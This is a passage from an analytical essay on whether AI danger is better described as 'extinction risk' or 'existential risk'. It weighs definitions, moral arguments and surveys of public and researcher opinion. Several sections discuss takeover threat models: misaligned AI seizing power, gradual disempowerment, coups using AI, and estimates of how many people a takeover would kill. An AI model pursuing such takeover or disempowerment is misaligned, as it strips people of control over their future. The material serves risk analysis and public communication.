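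That is a real problem in a debate among futurists, but less of one for a leaflet. Nearly all of its readers will take "human extinction" in its ordinary sense, which is what the campaigner means. Some may still not believe it. In Scripps News' *How AI could trigger the apocalypse, according to some researchers*, Nate Soares says that people often don't believe the warning that everyone would die. But disbelieving a warning is different from misunderstanding it, and a vaguer term would not necessarily make the warning more believable.

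### It is often what people mean

The case from accuracy is mainly Aird's. In the post on jargon, and in an earlier one for Convergence Analysis, Aird complains that people say "existential risk" when they are talking only about extinction. Aird suspects that many of them learned the term second-hand, so that its meaning changed a little each time someone passed it on, as in the children's game of telephone. The argument goes like this:

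1. Many people who say "existential risk" are talking only about extinction.
2. When they do so, they confuse outsiders and blur a useful technical term.
3. Therefore, they should say "extinction risk".

The advice to say "extinction risk" applies only to people who are talking about extinction, and not to a campaigner who worries that AI might rule over humanity forever. Aird wants to protect the broader term, "existential risk", by having people use it less often.

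Aird links to two posts and a podcast as evidence. Three examples are too few to show how common the habit is, but there are others. Andrew Critch, as described earlier, deliberately uses "existential risk" to mean only extinction. *Extinction of the human species* (2025), a scholarly review, gives Bostrom's broader definition but explains that it may use the terms interchangeably because it covers only scenarios related to extinction.

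Readers of the news usually get no such explanation. When Anthropic filed to sell shares to the public in October 2026, it told investors that advanced AI systems could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". Fortune's page title for the story, Nolan (2026), *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction*, replaces this phrase with "extinction", while the headline above the article uses "the end of humanity". A longer quotation in KSAT's *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include possible harms from runaway AI* (2026) mentions AI systems that people misuse or weaponise, or that act with a high degree of autonomy, but doesn't specify whether anyone would survive. Anthropic's lawyers may have meant extinction or chosen a term that covers more, and an investor can't tell which from the phrase alone.

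The confusion does more damage when someone attaches a number to the term. Cremer and Kemp complain that journalists repeatedly report Ord's one-in-six estimate as the chance of human extinction, and cite an article in *The New Yorker* as an example. Ord's estimate also covers unrecoverable collapse and dystopia. If, say, a third of the danger came from outcomes that people would survive, the chance of extinction would be one in nine. People can just as easily make the opposite mistake by calling an estimate of extinction risk "existential risk", which leaves out collapse and dystopia and makes the total look too small.

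It is less clear that the people Aird criticises are making a mistake. A commenter on Aird's post compared another philosophical term, "cluelessness", to "free will". Philosophers disagree about what free will is, but it would be odd to tell everyone else that they misuse the phrase. Aird replied that "free will" is also everyday English, whereas "existential risk" isn't. That was a fair distinction in 2020. Since then, Congress has written a definition into law that mentions only extinction, so an American official who uses "existential risk" in that sense is following the statute. Perhaps the term now has two meanings, which would weaken the charge of misuse. The practical advice still holds, because a writer who means extinction can avoid the ambiguity by saying so.

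One objection to the second premise is that the confusion is often harmless. If a speaker means extinction and the audience understands extinction, the message has got through. Greaves found that specialists disagree about the definition, so there may also be less precision to protect than Aird supposes. Aird answers that people need to remain aware that an existential catastrophe could happen without extinction. If "existential" comes to mean only extinction, researchers will need another word for the other catastrophes it now covers.

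Using the word "extinction" does not guarantee accuracy either. Chivers (2026), in *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning*, reports that Paul Christiano saw a meaningful risk of "catastrophic and irreversible loss of control in the very near term". Like Christiano's remarks in Axios, this is not quite a prediction of extinction, but anyone who read only the headline would think he had endorsed one.

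The New Republic's *Anthropic Insiders Casually Admit AI Could "Kill All Humans"* quotes Samuel Marks, a researcher at Anthropic, as writing that AI developers believe their technology could cause "human extinction (or similarly bad outcomes)". The words in brackets cover roughly what "existential" would have covered, in plainer words, but they don't specify what the similarly bad outcomes are.

### More moral views condemn it

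Some critics accept that "existential risk" has a precise meaning but object on moral grounds to what that meaning assumes. The best known of them come from inside the field. When Cremer and Kemp released the first version of *Democratising Risk* in 2021, Cremer worked at the Future of Humanity Institute in Oxford and Kemp at the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk in Cambridge.

"Democratising Risk" argues that a "techno-utopian approach" dominates the study of existential risk. This approach combines transhumanism, which sees great value in people becoming something more than human, total utilitarianism, which aims for the largest possible sum of well-being, and strong longtermism, the view that effects on the distant future can matter more than anything else. Under this approach, the worst thing about a catastrophe is that an enormous number of happy future beings, perhaps living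 as computer simulations, will never exist, rather than that it kills the people alive now.

Set out in steps, the argument for "extinction risk" is:

1. Almost every moral view condemns human extinction.
2. Whether a future has lost its "potential" depends on disputed ideas about what a good future would be.
3. A warning to the whole public should appeal to values that nearly everyone shares.
4. Therefore, the warning should be about extinction.

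Cremer and Kemp support the second premise by comparing two futures. In one, people live sustainably and fairly for the next billion years but make no major technological progress. In the other, humanity goes extinct in a nuclear war next year. Bostrom's definition puts both in the same category, though many people would consider the first a success.

Ord's definition seems more neutral because it doesn't specify what humanity's potential is. Ord hopes humanity will first make itself safe and then work out what it wants in a long collective discussion, the "Long Reflection". Cremer and Kemp reply that nobody can identify threats to humanity's potential without some idea of what it is. They also find technological assumptions in Ord's examples. Ord counts a permanent return to life without agriculture as an existential catastrophe, but Cremer and Kemp see no reason why someone who cares most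 about virtue, freedom or equality must agree.

Cremer and Kemp cite surveys to show how unusual the underlying philosophy is. In one, 23.6 per cent of philosophers identified with consequentialism, the family of views on which actions are judged by their results, and only some consequentialists are total utilitarians. In a 2007 survey of the World Transhumanist Association, 90 per cent of the 760 respondents were men. Neither survey sampled the general public. Cremer and Kemp accept that an unpopular view could still be correct, but they think it is risky for researchers in the field to rely on one when speaking for all humanity.

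Some effective altruists make a more tactical argument for separating extinction from "stagnation", in which humanity survives but never reaches an advanced technological future. People who have no interest in filling the universe with happy minds may not care about stagnation. If campaigners put both under "existential risk", these people may dismiss the whole category, even though extinction would kill them.

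*Why say 'longtermism' and not just 'extinction risk'?*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, applies similar reasoning to a related term. Its author had listened to the economist Tyler Cowen question the philosopher William MacAskill about longtermism. Cowen doubted that reasoning about consequences still works for extremely large populations, or that it can account for the value of funding the arts. The author thinks Cowen would not have raised these doubts if MacAskill had argued only for reducing extinction risk. This is a guess about one conversation, and the author admits that talk of a vast future might inspire more people than talk of extinction. Still, a narrower claim does give opponents fewer assumptions to attack.

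Most of the leaflet's readers will never have heard of Bostrom, so they can hardly object to assumptions in his definition. They will take "existential" to mean something about existence, as the dictionary does. The assumptions matter more when a journalist or a hostile politician looks the term up and finds what Bostrom wrote about halting technology. A campaign that wants such a halt might then have to explain why it uses his term.

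The premise that almost every moral view condemns extinction also needs qualification. Some philosophers deny that extinction would be enormously bad. Torres writes that the idea of digital beings succeeding biological humans is widespread in the technology industry, and regards some versions of it as support for extinction. People who hold either view are probably a small part of the public, though supporters of digital succession may have disproportionate influence over AI.

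A subtler difficulty is that people condemn extinction for different reasons. Torres distinguishes "Going Extinct", the process in which everyone dies, from "Being Extinct", the state of there being no more people. Someone who objects only to the process is objecting to about eight billion deaths, so they would see a disaster that killed 99 per cent of humanity as nearly as bad, and extinction would have no special importance to them. Cremer and Kemp cite the philosopher Elizabeth Finneron-Burns, who argues that extinction would be wrong because of the suffering and trauma it could cause, not because it would prevent future people from being born. The near-universal agreement that extinction would be bad may therefore be mostly about mass death. That agreement is still enough for a leaflet, since readers can support the same policy for different reasons.

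The third premise has a more serious weakness. Shared values can help a campaigner choose among true warnings, but a warning that appeals to them can still be false. If the campaigner thinks permanent rule by AI is the most likely catastrophe, a leaflet about extinction would mislead people about the danger, even though it would appeal to nearly everyone.

It would also be unnecessary, because most moral views condemn permanent subjection too. A liberal would object to the loss of freedom, and a utilitarian to any misery that came with it. Cremer and Kemp nearly concede this. They think agreement is much harder to reach about outcomes other than extinction, but they suggest that researchers could start by specifying "dystopias that most value theories wouldn't want", which would be easier than agreeing on humanity's potential. So the argument from moral breadth gives campaigners a good reason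 to leave out stalled technology and unsettled galaxies, but much less reason to leave out tyranny.

Benthall (2026), in *the potential of AI to cause human extinction (or similarly bad outcomes)*, is less willing to group the two together. Reacting to Marks's phrase, Benthall asks what outcomes could be similarly bad to human extinction. The post treats risk as a product:

*risk* = *hazard* × *exposure* × *vulnerability*

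The hazard is what might cause harm, the exposure is whatever of value it might harm, and the vulnerability is how easily it could do so. With extinction, the exposure is all human lives from some date onwards. Benthall says the exposure is different with domination by AI. The vulnerability is different too, because a study of how deadly viruses spread would reveal little about whether people could resist such domination. This is a good reason to describe the dangers separately, but it doesn't show that domination would be less bad.

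People have long disagreed about whether it is worse not to exist or to be miserable. Thomas Barlow, later a bishop, wrote an essay on this question in the 1630s. Its English translation, published in 1693, contains the *Oxford English Dictionary*'s earliest example of the word "existential", according to Grammarphobia.

Benthall also quotes a warning that Geoffrey Hinton gave on the BBC in September 2026. Hinton suggested that anyone who wanted to know what life is like when you are not the most intelligent species should "go ask a chicken". There are billions of chickens, so the comparison illustrates a harm other than extinction.

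## What does "extinction risk" leave out?

The main objection to "extinction risk" is that it leaves out futures in which humans survive but AI decides how they live and when they die, as people do for the chickens in Hinton's comparison. *Beyond Existential Risk* (2026), an essay from the research organisation Forethought, compares humans to giant pandas instead. A superintelligence with the wrong goals might cause an existential catastrophe without extinction by taking all power from humanity and creating a future of almost no value, while still conserving *Homo sapiens* as people have conserved pandas.

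A leaflet that mentions only extinction gives readers no reason to worry about a future in which people survive but have lost control to AI. How much this omission matters depends on whether people would be likely to survive a loss of control, which researchers dispute.

### How people could survive and still lose control

AI systems might seize power and then have no need to kill the people who used to hold it. According to a post on the AI Impacts blog, people find it harder to get resources and influence once they have to compete with more capable agents that have different goals. The post calls an AI that kills everyone and controls the world "a pretty wild corner case" of this general problem, and it treats unemployment and extinction caused by AI as basically the same issue.

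*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) describes how people could lose control without anyone seizing it. It argues that economies and governments serve people fairly well today partly because they need people. Pay for work accounts for about 60 per cent of US GDP, and consumer spending for about 70 per cent. People earn money by working, so companies compete to sell them things like coffee. Governments need citizens to pay taxes, staff offices and fight wars, which gives even autocrats some reason to keep them educated and reasonably content.

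Suppose AI then does nearly all of this work better and more cheaply. A company that insists on close human oversight loses business to one that doesn't. As wages shrink, people lose their power as customers. A government funded by taxes on AI profits has little reason to listen to voters, and the companies earning those profits can use them to influence laws and public opinion. Each change makes the next one harder to resist, even though no AI system has plotted against anyone.

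Kulveit and colleagues think this could end in two ways. In "relative disempowerment", people remain comfortable, perhaps on a basic income, while almost all economic activity serves purposes that have nothing to do with them. In "absolute disempowerment", AI systems outbid people for land and energy until many cannot afford necessities. They compare people in this second case to cattle on an industrial farm, fed and housed by systems they don't understand. Both outcomes could be existential catastrophes, but in the first, GDP would be growing and nobody need have died. David Krueger, a co-author, talks about "human extinction" when addressing parliamentarians. This is compatible with the paper, because he and his colleagues also argue there that permanent disempowerment "could plausibly lead to human extinction or similar outcomes".

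*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticizes the gradual scenario, pointing out that accounts of this kind assume uninterrupted progress in AI while people steadily lose power. This is a big assumption, because millions of newly unemployed people would still have votes for a while and might use them to interrupt that progress.

AI that obeyed orders could still help someone establish a permanent dictatorship. *AI-enabled coups*, a summary of a report, considers how one person or a small group could use advanced AI to take over a country, even an established democracy. It names heads of state, military officials and the leaders of the most advanced AI projects as the most likely to try. Today even a dictator relies on soldiers and civil servants, who can refuse orders. If AI could do their jobs, a dictator would no longer need them. A dictator with that much control would have no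 obvious reason to kill everyone, so an estimate of extinction risk would barely reflect this danger.

### Would an AI takeover kill everyone?

If a takeover were almost certain to kill everyone, "extinction risk" would leave out much less. Nate Soares gives the basic argument in *But why would the AI kill us?* that an AI completely indifferent to people would kill them. It would want energy and materials for its own projects, and living things contain both. Even if it left the Earth alone and collected all the sunlight, the Earth would freeze. It would also have a reason to get rid of people, since they had just built one superintelligence and might build a rival. And it wouldn't keep people out of fondness, the way some people still keep horses now that they have cars.

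One common reply is that the solar system is large enough for superintelligences to share with us. In *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth a little sunlight*, Yudkowsky answers by comparing sunlight to money. Earth receives about 0.000000045 per cent of the Sun's light, and the same share of the billionaire Bernard Arnault's roughly $170 billion is $77. Arnault could easily spend $77 on something he wanted, but he will not send it to you merely because he would hardly miss it. Yudkowsky says that whether he spends it depends almost entirely on whether he wants to.

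In a comment on Soares's post, Paul Christiano starts from the same tiny numbers but draws nearly the opposite conclusion. He guesses that killing humanity would give an AI between a billionth and a trillionth more resources. Even a faint preference for keeping people alive could outweigh so small a gain. Human societies devote more than a trillionth of their resources to many things they barely care about, and an AI might have some similarly weak regard for the civilisation that built it. Christiano puts the chance that a takeover would involve billions of deaths at about 50 per cent, rather than 99 per cent.

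Both sides accept that a superintelligence that didn't care about humans at all would probably kill everyone. They disagree mainly about whether it would care even slightly. Soares thinks that making an AI care a tiny bit, and keep caring as it becomes more capable, is almost as hard as giving it the right goals in general. He also thinks an AI that cared about "something kinda like humans" might replace us with an improved copy. He counts that as death, so the dispute is partly about what it means to survive.

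An AI that cared slightly about people might still kill them. Christiano worries most about war between AI systems, in which a few days' delay could decide the winner, so neither side could risk slowing down to avoid harming people. A relatively weak AI might also kill many people while taking over because it had no safer way to win.

Ryan Greenblatt tried to put all this into numbers in Redwood Research's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover*. If misaligned AI takes over, meaning AI that goes badly against its developers' intentions, Greenblatt guesses that there is about a 25 per cent chance of literal extinction. Most of that, 15 points, comes from runaway industry, which might boil the oceans as a by-product. The takeover itself contributes about 5 points, and AI that actively wants people dead about 4. In the other 75 per cent of cases, about 35 per cent of people die on average. The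 expected death toll is then about half of everyone alive:

25% + (75% × 35%) ≈ 51%

Greenblatt calls these "pretty low-effort notes". He guesses there is about an 85 per cent chance that AI would care about people even a little, while a commenter who accepted the structure of the argument put it at 10 to 15 per cent at most. Nobody has observed a superintelligence, so there is little evidence to settle this. The numbers are most useful for showing that well-informed people can expect a takeover and still doubt that it would cause extinction.

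In Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?*, Michael Vermeer describes how a research team at RAND studied whether AI could kill everyone, leaving aside whether it would try. Nuclear war would probably leave survivors, even if it used all of the world's 12,000 or so warheads. A disease that killed 99.99 per cent of people would leave more than 800,000 alive, and a few thousand might be enough to revive the species. A combination of diseases might kill everyone if the AI could also reach the communities that isolated themselves. A few hundred megatons of unusually powerful greenhouse gases might also do it. The team concluded that extinction would be very hard to bring about, though not impossible, and that the AI would need to keep operating after the society that supported it had collapsed.

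The Existential Risk Observatory, a campaign group, replied in *Yes RAND, AI Could Really Cause Human Extinction* that conquerors seldom kill all their subjects. In 1940 the bombing of Rotterdam killed about 1,150 people, and the Netherlands, a country of 9 million, surrendered. An AI that had gained control in a similar way would not have to cause extinction quickly, or at all.

This reply shifts the argument from killing everyone to controlling everyone, which looks like an evasion if the warning was only about extinction. Someone who has read the leaflet and then reads Vermeer could reasonably feel reassured, even though the RAND team never tested whether humanity could lose control. Vladimir Nesov similarly argues in *Levels of Doom* that many of Yudkowsky's arguments would still work if AI cared just enough to preserve humanity in some form, but people who expect to survive may dismiss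 them because he frames them around extinction.

### How the two terms change the numbers

The difference is easier to see with some made-up figures. Suppose the campaigner thinks there is a 20 per cent chance of a permanent AI takeover that leaves humanity with little of its potential, and that such a takeover would kill everyone in half of cases. Suppose there is also a separate 5 per cent chance of a permanent human tyranny that people survive. Setting aside every other danger, and assuming that the two outcomes never happen together:

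*extinction risk* = 20% × 50% = 10%

*existential risk* = 20% + 5% = 25%

Suppose someone finds a way to make AI more likely to spare people after a takeover, so that it kills everyone in only a quarter of takeovers. Extinction risk falls from 10 to 5 per cent, but existential risk stays at 25 per cent because a takeover is as likely as before. The table compares this intervention with two others, using illustrative figures.

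| Measure | Chance of takeover | Chance that a takeover kills everyone | Chance of human tyranny | Extinction risk | Existential risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 20% | 50% | 5% | 10% | 25% |
| Make AI likelier to spare people | 20% | 25% | 5% | 5% | 25% |
| Make takeover less likely | 10% | 50% | 5% | 5% | 15% |
| Put all advanced AI under one government | 10% | 50% | 20% | 5% | 30% |

Anyone who looked only at extinction risk would rate the three measures equally, since each halves it. But one leaves existential risk unchanged, one reduces it by ten points and one raises it. The last row assumes that a single government could control AI more carefully but could also more easily become a tyranny. A voter who had heard only about extinction might support that measure without seeing that danger.

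The broader figure can also mislead, because it doesn't fall with the measure that makes AI spare people. In a world of 8 billion, lowering the chance of extinction by 5 percentage points would save about 400 million lives on average. Most people would think that well worthwhile, even if the survivors lived under AI rule.

*Beyond Existential Risk* gives an example in which avoiding existential catastrophe is the wrong goal altogether. Terrorists have a 1 per cent chance of killing everyone with an engineered disease this century. A strong world government would remove this danger, but its authoritarian habits would make the whole future 5 per cent less valuable. To compare the two, let *P* be the chance of avoiding an existential catastrophe and *K* the average value of the future if humanity avoids one:

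*gain* = (*P*<sub>new</sub> − *P*<sub>old</sub>) × *K*<sub>old</sub> + *P*<sub>new</sub> × (*K*<sub>new</sub> − *K*<sub>old</sub>)

If a free future is worth 100, the first part is a gain of 1 and the second is a loss of 5, so the world government makes things worse by 4. Extinction risk and existential risk both fall to zero in this example, so the loss would not appear in either figure.

### What p(doom) measures

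The campaigner in the made-up example could honestly give a p(doom) of 10, 20 or 25 per cent, depending on whether "doom" meant extinction, AI takeover or any existential catastrophe. Axios's *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) warns that "doom" is "in the eye of the beholder", since some people mean literal extinction and others include the collapse of civilisation or a loss of control. It then lists several well-known people's estimates under the same label. Dario Amodei's 10 to 25 per cent is for a "catastrophic outcome", while Geoffrey Hinton's 10 to 20 per cent is for human extinction, according to Axios's other report that day. The two ranges may therefore measure different things.

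Nesov argues in *Low P(x-risk) as the Bailey for Low P(doom)* that a p(doom) of 20 per cent is compatible with an existential risk of 90 to 98 per cent. Someone might expect AI to leave humanity the solar system and keep the rest of the roughly four billion reachable galaxies for itself. Many people would not call that doom, but it counts as an existential catastrophe under Bostrom's definition because humanity would have lost nearly all of its potential. Nesov illustrates the resulting confusion with an interview in which Ben Mann of Anthropic gave an "x-risk" of 0 to 10 per cent. That would be unusually optimistic under Bostrom's definition, so Mann may have meant extinction.

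One commenter found it absurd that "existential risk" puts the loss of distant galaxies in the same category as the "immediate and violent death of everyone who lives". The complaint is fair, since most of the leaflet's readers would probably be content with a future confined to the solar system.

Nesov proposes giving separate figures for extinction and existential risk, and explaining what one thinks about permanent disempowerment. *Varieties of Doom* refuses to give a public p(doom) before explaining the seven layers of its "doom onion", because an opponent could quote the number without the explanation. Two figures and a sentence of explanation would be enough for most purposes, but they would be too long for a headline.

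### Extinction without an existential catastrophe

Conversely, Greaves allows that human extinction need not be an existential catastrophe if AI replaces humanity with beings who have good lives. Some people would welcome that outcome. Convergence Analysis quotes Ord as saying that "humanity" in his definition should include any new kinds of moral agents that people create.

A commenter on Nesov's post thought AI systems would probably be "better stewards of the cosmic endowment than people", meaning that they would make better use of the universe's resources. Someone with this view could expect humans to disappear and still not worry about existential risk in Bostrom's sense. In this case, only "extinction risk" covers what most people would fear.

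The exception depends on whether the successors, or any beings they create, can feel anything. Nobody has a reliable test for whether a machine can feel, so people could hand the future to beings that feel nothing without ever knowing it. In *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI*, Zvi Mowshowitz accepts that succession doesn't have to mean doom, but writes that making it go well "seems super hard".

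How humans disappear also matters. Greenblatt's estimate of extinction excludes cases where people make an informed choice to stop existing or to turn themselves into something very unlike humans. Replacing people after a massacre would be different, even if the replacements were happy. A definition based only on the value of the future could miss that difference.

### Is it enough to name the clearest outcome?

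Campaigners who say "extinction" can reply that a public warning doesn't have to list everything that might go wrong. A sign at a railway crossing can warn of death without mentioning injury. Nobody feels deceived, and staying off the track prevents both.

The reply works well for people who, like Soares and Yudkowsky, expect extinction. *The Problem*, a statement from their institute, MIRI, calls extinction "the expected outcome" of superintelligence built with present methods. A MIRI leaflet that led with a milder outcome would misrepresent the institute's view.

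Although Nesov complains about arguments that mention only extinction, he gives another reason to focus on it. Many people already feel powerless and are fairly content, so disempowerment may not sound like a disaster to them. A campaigner who worries about extinction but talks about existential risk may end up defending a claim that doesn't alarm the audience. Nesov calls a focus on extinction "a good fence to maintain" in the campaign against AI killing everyone.

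But another commenter on Soares's post objected that people can also name an outcome in a warning because it is frightening. The commenter argued that most people care much more about whether they and their families will be killed than about who controls distant galaxies. A speaker who cares mainly about the galaxies but tells people, without good reason to believe it, that they will almost certainly die is using a false claim to recruit them. The commenter compared this to climate activists falsely saying that a missed emissions target would soon kill everyone.

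Soares denied misleading anyone. He cared most about the long-term future, but he also thought that nearly every realistic outcome of failure involved something he would plainly call death. He agreed that he shouldn't say "humanity will die" if he meant that humanity would be confined to the solar system with primitive technology. His defence depends on his forecast. Someone with Greenblatt's forecast could not honestly use the same words, because they would expect that a takeover would more likely leave some people alive.

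Such a person could still say that AI *could* cause human extinction. In Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026), Evan Hubinger uses "could" and then gives a personal estimate of more than 10 per cent within the next decade. He names the outcome, so readers know what he is estimating.

The campaigner in the made-up example could do the same with 10 per cent. This would be true, but it would make the total danger look smaller than the campaigner believes it is. A headline giving a 25 per cent chance of extinction would be false, because 15 of those percentage points are for futures in which people survive.

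The policy the leaflet promotes also matters. If the leaflet promotes a halt to superintelligence, leaving out survivable takeovers does little harm, since a successful halt would prevent those too. But if it promotes putting all advanced AI under one government, it needs to mention tyranny, because in the table that measure halves the risk of extinction but makes tyranny four times as likely.

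## Does the choice of words change how people judge the danger?

The campaigner in the made-up example gave different figures for extinction risk and existential risk because the two terms cover different outcomes. A wording effect, by contrast, is a change in people's answers when a question describes the same outcome in different words. Readers would show this effect if they took both terms to mean that everyone dies but found one more alarming. Readers who took "existential risk" to mean a threat to an institution, such as baseball or law schools, would instead be judging a smaller danger.

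Either kind of difference would matter to someone writing a leaflet. A definition in the first paragraph might clear up a misunderstanding, but it would help much less if readers understood the word and found it melodramatic.

No published experiment appears to have randomly assigned people to read about either the "existential risk" or the "extinction risk" from AI and then compared their answers, so the evidence is all indirect. The closest experiments on AI varied the topic people read about but not the term for the danger. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* describes three experiments with 10,800 people, which compared stories about doomsday with stories about present harms such as biased systems. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (2025) describes a test on 1,063 people in which existential risk was the weakest of several themes, but that result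 may reflect the theme rather than the term.

### "Go extinct" or "be wiped out"

One small study compared two ways of describing extinction, though not extinction caused by AI. In July 2018 an intern at the Centre for Effective Altruism surveyed 395 Americans through Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online tasks. One group estimated the chance that humans would "go extinct" within 50, 100 and 500 years, and the other estimated the chance that they would "be wiped out". The write-up, *Public Opinion about Existential Risk*, reports no significant difference between the two groups' answers. The median estimates across both groups were 1, 5 and 20 per cent.

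The study could have missed a fairly large effect. Answers to the 100-year question averaged 16 per cent but varied widely, with a standard deviation of 23 points. With about 200 people in each group, the study had a good chance of detecting a gap between the averages only if it was at least 6 or 7 points. If one phrase had produced an average of 14 per cent and the other 18, the study would probably have missed the difference. Both phrases are also plain English for the same event, so the comparison can't show what happens when one of the terms is jargon.

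The same write-up gives a good reason to distrust small differences between surveys. The researcher Spencer Greenberg had earlier asked two samples of more than 200 people on Mechanical Turk the same question, in the same words, about extinction within 50 years. The median answer was 1 per cent in one sample and 0.00001 per cent in the other, a hundred thousand times lower. Greenberg's list of eighteen options included six below 1 per cent, whereas the lowest option in an earlier survey of 2,073 people in four countries was 1 per cent, labelled "No chance, almost no chance". Someone who thinks extinction very unlikely would have to pick quite different numbers in that survey and in Greenberg's.

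### How AI researchers answered

The best evidence that wording affects how people judge the danger from AI comes from *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024), a survey of 2,778 AI researchers in the autumn of 2023. Each participant received one of three questions about the chance of "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". The outcome was the same in each question, but the cause or the period changed.

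| Cause and period in the question | Respondents | Average answer | Median answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Future AI advances | 1,321 | 16.2% | 5% |
| Human inability to control future advanced AI systems | 661 | 19.4% | 10% |
| Future AI advances, within the next 100 years | 655 | 14.4% | 5% |

The third question covers only the next century, so it makes sense that its average was lower than the first's. The second question is also narrower than the first, because losing control of AI is only one way AI could cause extinction. A terrorist might use a perfectly obedient system to design a plague, for example. Answers to the second question should therefore be no higher than answers to the first, but their average was about 3 points higher and their median was twice as high.

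Given the spread of the answers, chance alone would produce a gap this large between the averages in fewer than one in a hundred surveys. The 2022 edition of the survey, which had far fewer participants, found a gap in the same direction. Each participant saw at most one of the three questions, so nobody contradicted themselves. Perhaps mentioning a specific cause made the catastrophe easier to imagine.

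The form of the answer had a larger effect. In a separate question, the researchers asked participants to suppose that machines would one day do every task better and more cheaply than people, and then to divide 100 per cent between outcomes ranging from extremely good to extremely bad. The worst category, "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)", received 9 per cent on average. That is little more than half the average for the first question in the table, even though the category covers at least as many outcomes and the question assumes that very powerful AI exists. The median was 5 per cent for both questions, so most of the difference in the averages came from people who gave high answers. Grace and colleagues regard the answers to all these questions as mostly consistent, which is fair if one looks only at the medians.

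Their survey also asked when machines would be able to do all *tasks* better than people, and the forecast gave a 50 per cent chance by 2047. When they asked about all *occupations*, the date for a 50 per cent chance was 2116. An occupation is roughly a set of tasks, so the change of noun seems to have moved the forecast by about 70 years, though the questions differed in other ways too. They also cite a study by Karger and others in which college graduates' estimates of existential risks from AI differed by a factor of nearly a million depending on how the researchers asked. The estimates were much lower when people first saw the odds of some other unlikely events.

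None of this shows which of the two terms would worry people more. All three of the main questions combine extinction with permanent disempowerment, so they are closer to questions about existential catastrophe than about extinction. A researcher who answered 10 per cent might have been thinking only of futures in which people survive.

### One sentence, several audiences

Pollsters have asked several groups of people about the Center for AI Safety's sentence on "the risk of extinction from AI." The wording was the same each time, so it can't explain any differences between the groups' answers.

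The research organisation Rethink Priorities asked 2,407 American adults about the statement a few days after it came out in 2023. It estimated that 59 per cent of the public agreed and 26 per cent disagreed. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) compares two other surveys. In July 2023, 70 per cent of 1,001 American voters agreed with the statement, but in 2024 about 40 per cent of 273 Harvard undergraduates did. Among 89 people who came to hear Soares speak at Harvard in 2026, 93 per cent agreed before the talk.

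Agreement with the same words therefore ranged from about 40 to 93 per cent. The last group had chosen to attend a talk about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, so high agreement was to be expected. But even the two national polls, taken about a month apart, differ by 11 points, perhaps because one surveyed all adults and the other only voters. A campaigner comparing a poll about "extinction" with another about "existential risk" could easily mistake a gap of this size for an effect of the wording.

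Some people disagreed with the CAIS statement on AI because of the word "extinction". In Rethink Priorities' *Why some people disagree with the CAIS statement on AI*, 23.4 per cent of those who disagreed rejected the idea that AI would cause extinction, though some of them accepted that it might pose other risks. A broader term might have won over a few of these people, but it wouldn't have persuaded the larger number whose main objection was that other problems mattered more.

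### What the polls of 2025 and 2026 asked

Three polls in 2026 asked Americans about AI and the end of humanity, and got 27, 63 and 73 per cent.

The lowest figure is from a poll of 3,008 registered voters for the magazine *The Argument*, taken between 29 May and 3 June. Jain's *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (2026) reports that 27 per cent said it was likely that humanity would go extinct because of AI. The middle figure is from a *Politico* poll of 2,064 adults, taken between 13 and 15 September, on the risk that AI would destroy humanity. Blaze Media's *Poll* (2026) reports that 17 per cent thought this almost certain, 20 per cent saw a significant risk and 26 per cent a moderate one. The highest figure is from Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), published on 30 September, in which 38 per cent were very concerned and 35 per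 cent somewhat concerned that future AI could threaten human survival.

The three questions asked for different judgements, so the results don't establish that "extinct" makes people sceptical or that "survival" makes them anxious. A person who thought there was a 20 per cent chance that AI would kill everyone could consistently tell the first pollster that it wasn't likely, the second that there was a moderate risk, and the third that they were very concerned. The first poll also came before September, when Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic brought the subject widespread news coverage.

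Polls that ask how "concerned" people are can be hard to interpret. In April 2023 YouGov asked 20,810 Americans how concerned they were that AI would "cause the end of the human race on Earth", and 46 per cent were very or somewhat concerned. Rethink Priorities pointed out that people might be reporting how likely they thought this was, how bad it would be, or how anxious they felt. When it asked Americans that month how much they worried in their daily lives about AI, an estimated 72 per cent worried only a little or not at all.

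A time limit made a large difference as well. In a YouGov poll that gave no date, 44 per cent thought it very or somewhat likely that AI would cause human extinction. Rethink Priorities estimated that only 22 per cent thought this at least moderately likely within 50 years, and 9 per cent within ten. These are reasonable answers to three different questions. Quoting the 44 per cent beside a claim about the next decade would misrepresent what people told YouGov.

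Some answers are harder to reconcile. In a later poll, *Vast majorities of Democrats and Republicans are concerned about technology's effect*, YouGov asked about the possibility that "a technology" would end the human race. Only 41 per cent were concerned, a lower share than for AI alone, though AI is a technology and concern should have been at least as high. Opinion may have shifted between the two polls, or "a technology" may give people nothing to picture. The AI researchers similarly gave higher answers when the question named a specific cause.

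Other questions concern milder outcomes. Half of the 2,000 American adults in a survey by the Future of Life Institute (2025) thought it very likely that advanced AI developed without proper safeguards would cause "significant harm to humanity", a phrase that would also cover a severe global depression. The figure is evidence that people distrust unregulated AI, but weak evidence that they expect extinction or existential catastrophe in Bostrom's sense.

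Showing people a list also affects their answers, because they may tick something they would never have thought of. In YouGov's *Artificial Intelligence* (2025), 1,128 Americans chose up to three likely causes of human extinction from a list, and nuclear war came first with 55 per cent. For *British public perception of existential risks*, Elsey and Moss (2024) asked 1,452 British adults to write down three likely causes of extinction in the next century without any prompting, and estimated that 9 per cent of the public would mention AI. When YouGov included AI in a list for Britons in 2023, 17 per cent chose it. The figure for climate change was higher without prompting (58 per cent) than with the list (38 per cent), so the lower unprompted figure for AI isn't simply due to people leaving blanks. Elsey and Moss suggest that people may not think of AI until someone mentions it, or may worry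 about looking silly.

The Existential Risk Observatory has repeatedly asked samples of Americans to list three events that "could potentially cause human extinction within the next 100 years". The share who included AI was 7 per cent in December 2022, 12 per cent in April 2023, 15 per cent in April 2024 and 24 per cent in its most recent survey, of 300 people. The Observatory calls the method rough and doesn't put much weight on the 24 per cent by itself. But a change in wording can't explain the rise, because the question stayed the same.

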